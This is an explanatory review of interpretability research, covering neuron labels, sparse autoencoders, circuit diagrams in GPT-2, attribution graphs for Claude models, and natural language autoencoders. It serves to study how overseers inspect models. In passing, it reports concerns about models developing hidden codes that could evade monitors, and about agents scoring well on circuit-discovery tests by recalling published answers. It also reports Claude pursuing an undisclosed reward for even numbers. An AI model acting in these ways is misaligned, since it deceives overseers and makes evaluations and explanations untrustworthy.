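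A detection test would give the label a mediocre score. Of 50 active passages chosen at random, about 15 would be legal, and hardly any of the 50 inactive ones would be. A judge who followed the label exactly would get about 65 of the 100 right. If the test instead used the 50 strongest active passages, the judge would get nearly all 100 right. Either version would hide the label's low precision, because the judge would almost never see an inactive legal passage.

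In real networks too, the inputs that activate a neuron or feature most strongly are a poor guide to the rest. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small part of its causal effect, and that the inputs causing its lower activations are often very different from those causing its highest. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, which is more accurate but no longer fits in one short phrase. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that label scores for SAE features fell significantly when the test used only random fragments of text, though they were still higher than the scores for the alternatives tested.

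A label also depends on which texts the researcher collects. A researcher who collected court judgments would find that "legal text" described a feature almost perfectly, while one who collected cookbooks would label the same feature "recipe instructions." Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google called this an "interpretability illusion" in 2021, after finding that neurons in BERT, a language model, could seem to encode one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another.

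### Checking the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the GPT-2 labels that had scored at least 0.8. By their count, about 1,700 labels, or 0.6% of the total, had scored that high. For each label, they had a language model write sentences containing words that fit it, and checked whether the neuron was active on those words. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and checked whether those words fit the label.

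The best labels in the collection had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, so on average half of what activated a neuron did not fit its label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday and on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on one about Thursday. The labels still did much better than labels assigned to neurons at random, which matched almost nothing.

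The original scores also had a correlation of only 0.1 with the accuracy of the 300 labels, as measured by combining precision and recall. One reason may be that all 300 had similar scores, which weakens any correlation. Huang and colleagues illustrate another reason with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has a label that also covers "2001". The original test used ten pieces of text, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. A random piece of text hardly ever contains "2001", so the label would probably get a perfect score even though its precision is 50%.

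Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the effects that their labels suggest. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron labelled "years" carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They tried similar swaps for labels about numbers, verbs, times and places. No single neuron changed the output in the expected way on any task. Groups of neurons with relevant labels mostly had no more effect than random groups of the same size. Groups with labels about numbers did better than random ones, but they were still far less effective than groups of the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept.

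Despite this failure, the labels may still be right about what activates the neurons. A network can spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, so that changing one or a few makes no difference. But an engineer who wanted to change how GPT-2 handles places could not use the labels to find the right neurons. OpenAI acknowledged that its labels describe only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. The label "full stops" would be accurate for a neuron that is active on full stops, whether that neuron helps later layers predict a capital letter or helps count sentences.

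Many of the labels are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as computer code, might work better. This would remove the vagueness, but fewer people could read the labels.

### Neurons or other directions?

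The low scores might be due to the neurons rather than the labels. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. A layer's first principal component is the direction along which its activations vary most from image to image. Each later component is the direction along which they vary most among those perpendicular to all the earlier components.

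In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variation, but it takes 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. This comparison is bound to favour principal components, because they are defined to capture as much variation as possible, but the gap is large enough that someone who studied 42 neurons in that layer would miss most of what varies in it. Dey and colleagues also ran a test that does not favour principal components by definition. They removed principal components or neurons one after another, starting with those that varied most, and measured how accurately AlexNet still classified images. In most layers, accuracy fell more when they removed principal components.

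They also tested whether people could make sense of individual neurons and principal components. For each one, 22 participants saw two rows of pictures, one ordered from inputs with low values to inputs with high values and the other shuffled. Participants had to pick the row that changed smoothly from left to right. They did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer, and the difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. The task is easier than labelling, since a person can see that a row changes smoothly without being able to describe the change. Principal components also cannot fully resolve superposition, because a layer never has more of them than it has neurons.

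Neurons still match more visual concepts than arbitrary directions do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted the different visual concepts that matched individual neurons in one layer of AlexNet, then repeated the count with randomly rotated directions in place of the neurons. The number of concepts fell by 80%.

A larger study with people supports learning a dictionary of directions. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 participants. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary direction, nine images for contrast, and two new images. They had to choose the new image that belonged with the first nine. In ResNet50, another image classifier, they were right 78.8% of the time for neurons and 83.5% for dictionary directions.

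Colin and colleagues noticed that participants could sometimes succeed without seeing the pattern, for example by ruling out an image of a monkey because the contrast images were all monkeys. They repeated the experiment with contrast images from similar categories, and the gap widened to 76.2% for neurons against 85.1% for learned directions. This is good evidence that people recognise learned directions more easily than neurons. It is only indirect evidence for SAEs, because the study learned its directions with a different method, non-negative matrix factorisation, chosen partly because SAEs are sensitive to their training settings.

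### Good labels from random networks

An SAE can have features with good labels even when the network it describes has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random parameters. In many settings, the labels' scores and the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations were both about as good as those for trained models. The labels fail this test in the same way that heat maps fail the scrambled-weights test.

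This is likely because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives. An SAE could find a direction in it that is active on the word "stop". The label "the word 'stop'" would be accurate, but it would not describe anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient, and recommend comparing every result with one from a random network and measuring how abstract the features are.

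Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. One version fixed the features' directions at random values. Another used a random encoder, the part that determines what activates each feature. A third, which they call "soft-frozen", started with random directions and let them move only a limited distance during training.

The soft-frozen SAEs' labels scored 0.88 in the detection test, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE of the same design. They also matched the fully trained SAE in a test of causal effect, in which researchers replace some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. If random directions with small adjustments can score this well, high scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

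A defender of SAEs could reply that the allowed adjustments were large enough to move the soft-frozen directions well towards real features. These directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

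The versions with random parts that stayed completely fixed support this reply. In one comparison, they explained only about 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal SAE and 79% for a soft-frozen one. They also did worse on the Paris test, where only about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7 when the encoder was fixed. However, the fixed versions came close to normal SAEs at finding a single feature that identifies a given topic or sentiment, probably because a dictionary of 73,728 features will contain some good matches by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a case against using them.

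### What the features leave out

Even a perfect label for every feature would not describe everything in a layer. The SAE that explained 85% of the variation left 15% unreconstructed, and no feature or label describes that part. It may affect the network's output more or less than its size suggests. Anyone who builds a circuit diagram from SAE features has to account for it.

The part that an SAE reconstructs can also be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding together a few features at a time from a list of 3,200, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. Some features were common and others rare, as in real text. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. They found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. The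 artificial features pointed in random directions and occurred independently of one another, so real networks may be easier or harder to decompose. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a network lacks a concept just because no SAE feature has a label for it.

Another approach is to train the network so that its own neurons are easier to label. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. Labels for 100 of its neurons scored 0.866 on average in a detection test, against 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. An ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 0.667, so most of the improvement came from the limit on activity rather than the extra neurons. The test chose active passages in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, which would inflate the score of a label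 like "fires on legal text".

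## How much of a network's computation does a circuit diagram account for?

A label describes one neuron or feature. To explain why the network refused a loan, the bank's engineer would also need to know how the labelled parts affect one another and the decision. Researchers describe these effects with a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that they claim carries out a particular task. They usually draw it as boxes joined by arrows. The diagram is easier to follow than the network because it omits most of the network, so its value depends on how much the omitted parts matter to the task.

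### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They claim that these heads carry out a simple rule that is enough for the task: list the names in the sentence, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

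They measured the model's performance with logits, the scores a language model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task, probably because it compares the correct name with every other word, not just the other name.

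At each word position, an attention head gives a weight to every position up to that point and copies information from the positions with high weights. Researchers say that the head "attends to" those positions. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
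| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, stop the name movers attending to "John", the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
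| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's output only along a chosen route, such as the direct route to the logits. They took the replacement output from a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". They held the outputs of the other heads fixed so that the change could not reach the logits through another head.

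Wang and colleagues patched the direct route and found that three heads, which attended strongly to "Mary", did most to favour the correct name. They also calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so they called these heads name movers. Next they patched the routes into the name movers, which revealed the S-inhibition heads, and then the routes into the S-inhibition heads.

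The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name "John" and the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. The logit difference was then roughly 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name, and t is 1 for the correct name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The position signal therefore has a larger effect than the name signal. When both signals are reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

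The diagram contains no neurons, even though every layer of GPT-2 has a block of them, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word position separately. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running when they tested the circuit. In a separate check, they found that the model could still do the task without any single MLP except the first, but failed when all the later ones were removed together. The MLPs must contribute something essential that the diagram does not show.

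### What the 87% score measures

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original. They call this measure the circuit's faithfulness, but it compares only outputs, so it is closer to the fidelity of a stand-in rule than to a comparison of internal steps.

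The score also compares averages, which can hide errors. Suppose the model had a logit difference of 3.56 on every sentence. A circuit with a difference of 5 on half the sentences and 1.2 on the other half would still average 3.10 and score 87%, even though it didn't match the model on any sentence.

A smaller circuit, with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, did better on this test. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. Anyone who judged circuits by this score alone would choose the smaller one and miss the backup heads.

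Wang and colleagues therefore added a test they call completeness, which asks whether the circuit and the model react in the same way to damage. For any set K of heads in the circuit, the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the whole model. This test catches hidden spare parts. Suppose a model has two copies of the same mechanism and either one is enough. A diagram of one copy would pass the faithfulness test. If a researcher removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, but the model still works. GPT-2 small has spare parts of this kind. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over.

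Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test one by one. The full circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups, and the 13-head circuit did much worse. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire preference for the correct name. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning. The full circuit did about as badly as the smaller one on this harder test.

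A third test, minimality, checks that every head in the circuit contributes. Every head passed, but for some the effect was as small as 1% of the original logit difference. Together, the tests show that the diagram accounts for most of GPT-2's average preference for the right name when all its heads are working. The diagram is a much poorer guide to what the model would do with some of its heads disabled.

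### A different ablation sets a different task

The 87% also depends on what replaces the missing heads' outputs. Wang and colleagues first tried zeros, which gave noisy results, because later parts of the model may rely on a head's usual output. They then used each head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, averaging within each template to preserve the grammar. Averages over the original sentences, which all repeat a name, would have kept the information that some name was repeated, so the circuit would not have needed to detect it.

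The circuit therefore doesn't have to show how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next, since the averages already supply that information. It explains why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", which is the kind of contrast people usually want explained. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. They conclude that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, so a figure such as 87% means little unless the ablation method is stated.

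The choice of sentences matters too. According to the diagram, the model rules out "John" because it is repeated, so Wang and colleagues tried repeating both names. In one example, they added a sentence, after the trip to the store and before John's gift of a bottle of milk, saying that Mary had a good day. The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

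The diagram led to a correct prediction about new sentences, which is good evidence for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without the diagram. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" in these sentences, a behavior the diagram does not cover.

Because this circuit is so well documented, researchers might use it as an answer key when testing whether an AI agent can discover circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads and lists individual ones, though GPT-5 credits the work to Anthropic rather than Redwood Research, where most of its authors worked. An agent built on such a model could score well by recalling the published answer instead of examining the network.

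### From Dallas to Austin

Attention heads are large components that can do several jobs, so later work has built diagrams from features instead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it could identify the state as Texas and then find its capital.

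The simplified diagram supports the second account. Its arrows connect labelled groups of features, with one path running from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does work out the state, although it also uses a shortcut.

A diagram like this is the last stage of a long process, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. It starts with a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder does the work of the MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations:

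a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ), ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the vector of activations entering the MLP in layer ℓ, a_ℓ gives the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. The matrices E and D are learned, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one.

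The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active at each word or word fragment, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%. The error was 11.5% for a smaller research model with 18 layers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the research model with its transcoder, the most likely next word stayed the same in only about half of their tests. They tested words that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match may be better on easier text.

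The researchers then remove this mismatch for one prompt at a time. They add an error node for every MLP to supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention weights, and the scaling factors that keep activations in a normal range, at their values from the original model's run. The output on that prompt now matches the original model's exactly, but only because these corrections force the match.

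Freezing also makes the arrows simple to calculate. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by a fixed weight, and a feature's input is the sum of the arrows leading into it. For example, "say Austin" might receive 2 from "Texas", 1.5 from "say a capital" and 0.5 from an error node. Features would then account for 3.5 of the 4 units, or 87.5%. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a completeness score from such shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

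The resulting attribution graph can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it. The usual settings keep about 10% of the nodes and about one in 500 arrows, while completeness falls by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, keeping 236 nodes gave a completeness score of 0.87, keeping 55 gave 0.70 and keeping 27 gave 0.58.

Researchers then group the remaining features by hand. In another prompt, three features were active on the word "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered, so Ameisen and colleagues merged them. Grouping discards the differences between features, but it often seems necessary because the transcoder divides some concepts very finely. For example, twelve prompts all led Claude 3.5 Haiku to say "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

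The researchers also leave out parts they consider boring. In a graph about arithmetic, for example, they omit features that indicate a maths problem. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explain, so the completeness scores apply only to the pruned graphs and not to the handful of boxes that most readers see.

### Where the graph goes blank

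The most serious omission is how the model computes its attention patterns, which the attribution graph treats as fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct.

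An attribution graph of the Mary and John sentence would probably have the same problem. Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, but the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. The graph could therefore show "Mary" reaching the output but not why the name movers attended to "Mary" instead of "John". The GPT-2 diagram explains this step but omits the MLPs, which attribution graphs cover in detail.

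Error nodes can also cut an explanation short, because nothing in the graph leads into them. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could trace the refusal no further. The graphs also normally show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising a familiar name suppresses features for "can't answer". To explain why the model gave an answer, researchers may need to know why those features were inactive.

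Even an accurate transcoder can reach the right result in a different way from the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged this chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model does build up the signal step by step.

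### Testing the arrows

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas diagram on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" produced answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had just memorised "Austin".

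Some of these checks are weaker than they look. Suppressing a feature almost always changes the features it points to directly, because the researchers calculated the arrows from the same weights and kept attention frozen. Changes in the model's answer are better evidence, but to produce them the researchers often had to push features well below zero, rather than just switching them off, which suggests that the labelled features are only part of the mechanism.

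Broader tests gave mixed results. On 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in both models. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the gap between them grew considerably over further layers. An arrow between nearby layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows.

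Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is their own judgement, not a measured score, and they drew their published examples from the successes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) likewise claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Outside researchers can now make their own estimates on other models using the open-source library from *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which its developers tried on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

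### When many circuits pass the same test

Even if a circuit passes every test, other circuits could pass them too. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense. They used networks small enough that they could check nearly every possible explanation.

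One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm for XOR could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check succeeds. Both algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are 1, the first algorithm's "at least one" check succeeds, while both of the second algorithm's checks fail.

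Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fitted the neuron's activations. A circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that might carry out each step. To test a match, they copied intermediate values from one run to another, in both the algorithm and the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

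Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

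These counts probably overstate the disagreement, since two circuits count as different even if only one connection differs. The finding that two distinct algorithms both pass is more troubling, because anyone asking how the network computes XOR would get two incompatible answers.

An engineer who only wants to predict or change a network's output can reasonably use any circuit that allows it, but success at this doesn't show that the circuit describes how the network works. Two explanations that agree on every tested input may also give different predictions for a new one.

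One way to choose among competing circuits is to take the smallest. Méloux and colleagues found that size did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a very different account. Stricter tests look more promising. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used is a step in this direction, since a circuit fails it if it leaves out a working duplicate of one of its parts.

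Large language models may not have this problem to the same degree. They use each neuron for far more tasks than a network that computes only XOR, and the results for several gates suggest that this helps. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the 13-head and 26-head circuits in GPT-2 small both passed the faithfulness test.

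### Dividing up the weights

Both the GPT-2 heads and the transcoder features may be the wrong units. A head can do several jobs, and a transcoder is a separate network that only imitates the original. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the model's own weights instead. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

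W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each subcomponent measures how strongly the pattern v_c is present in the incoming activations and adds the pattern u_c to the output in proportion. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. An extra component holds the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, so together they always add up to the original weights.

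VPD looks for subcomponents, only a few of which are needed for any given input. Suppose a model has 1,000 of them and needs three to close a bracket. Removing the other 997 all at once would be a weak test, because the effects of removing some could cancel the effects of removing others. VPD requires the output to stay roughly the same when any combination of the 997 is wholly or partly removed. It cannot try every combination, so during training it searches for the ones that change the output most.

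This requirement also makes it easier to combine explanations of different inputs. If closing a bracket needs three subcomponents and choosing a pronoun needs five others, a model with all eight should still do both. Attribution graphs may not combine this way, because each graph's error nodes and attention weights come from a single prompt.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that the subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and less likely to split one concept into many. VPD also works on attention, which attribution graphs take as given. Many of the attention subcomponents were spread over several heads, so a diagram with one box per head, like the one for GPT-2, may have its boundaries in the wrong places. The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions,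 with the result they expected. These results come from one small model, and it is not yet known whether the method works on one the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Even a perfect decomposition would leave much to explain. VPD favours a short list of the parameters that a network uses on each input, but this is only a proxy for a short description of what the network computes with them. Ten subcomponents could interact in a way that takes pages to describe, and several hundred could together do something as simple as closing a bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues hold that interpretability requires the shortest description, but they leave open what kind of description that should be. They offer their subcomponents as a basis for further analysis.

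## Can a network's internal state be translated into English?

The boxes in a circuit diagram mean little to a reader until someone labels them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is meant to make that labeling unnecessary. It uses one language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the bank used a language model to read loan applications, its engineer could get a paragraph about the model's state at any word of an application. Anthropic announced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The subtitle overstates the evidence, because a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be mostly false.

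### From an activation to a paragraph and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA starts as two copies of the model it will explain. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word would normally be. It is not given the text that produced the activation. It writes four or five short passages, in fewer than 500 tokens (words or word fragments).

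The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a learned linear formula converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. If h is the activation and z the description, training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The researchers first scale every activation to the same length, so the description has to convey only its direction.

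Training does not work well if both copies start unchanged. The verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore give the pair a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list what a language model would probably be using at that point to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Opus 4.5 receives only the passage, so its lists are guesses.

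The main training then uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. The verbaliser describes an activation and earns a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's output is to the original activation. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, with the real activations as its targets. The reward does not depend on whether a description is true or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The warm start helps prevent this, as does a penalty for drifting too far from the verbaliser's earlier way of writing.

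### What the reconstruction score measures

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many activations. If guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The Claude NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

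An FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the description is true. If a verbaliser wrote "Ohio" whenever the activation represented Texas, and "Texas" whenever it represented Ohio, the reconstructor would learn to swap them back and the score would not drop.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, then gave the results to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. It fell much more when they removed contradictions or condensed a description to two or three sentences, but those changes also remove information. These results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. The tests would not reveal a code like the Texas and Ohio swap, because both names are the same in French.

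*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the summer of 2026, shows that descriptions can be almost entirely false and still score nearly as well. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and for one NLA's warm start they asked Claude to write false statements instead of its best guesses. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with a normal warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 judged only 0.7% of the NLA's claims about the text to be accurate.

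The reconstructor may have relied mostly on a few true words. Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, but it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. Another NLA reached 0.67 after a warm start that used only the final paragraph of each list, which is about the last token. The false claims may also have helped, because they were often loosely related to the passage and the reconstructor could have learned which passages each kind of falsehood tended to go with.

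The reconstructor can also infer a lot without a description, because it is a copy of most of the model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for another small model, Qwen3-8B, and gave it only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64. A verbaliser could therefore get a fairly high score by quoting the end of the text, but a reader would learn nothing new about the model from the quotation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some quotation in their descriptions, though it did not dominate.

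### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

The score cannot show that a description is right, but an intervention can test part of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes for this couplet before it starts the second line. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6 at the line break also mentioned a rabbit several times.

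To test whether this part of the description mattered, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original).

They then added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

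The experiment shows that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, and that the word "rabbit" in the description corresponds to something in that activation. But the description also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and quoted a line about painting in a white jacket. Neither was in the prompt, and the edit did not test them. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning, so the choice of layer may partly explain the lack of effect on Opus 4.6.

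Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran another experiment to address the possibility that the edit merely made the model more likely to write "mouse" because that word was in the edited text. The system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the activation had less effect. Making the word "penalty" more likely would not by itself produce odd numbers.

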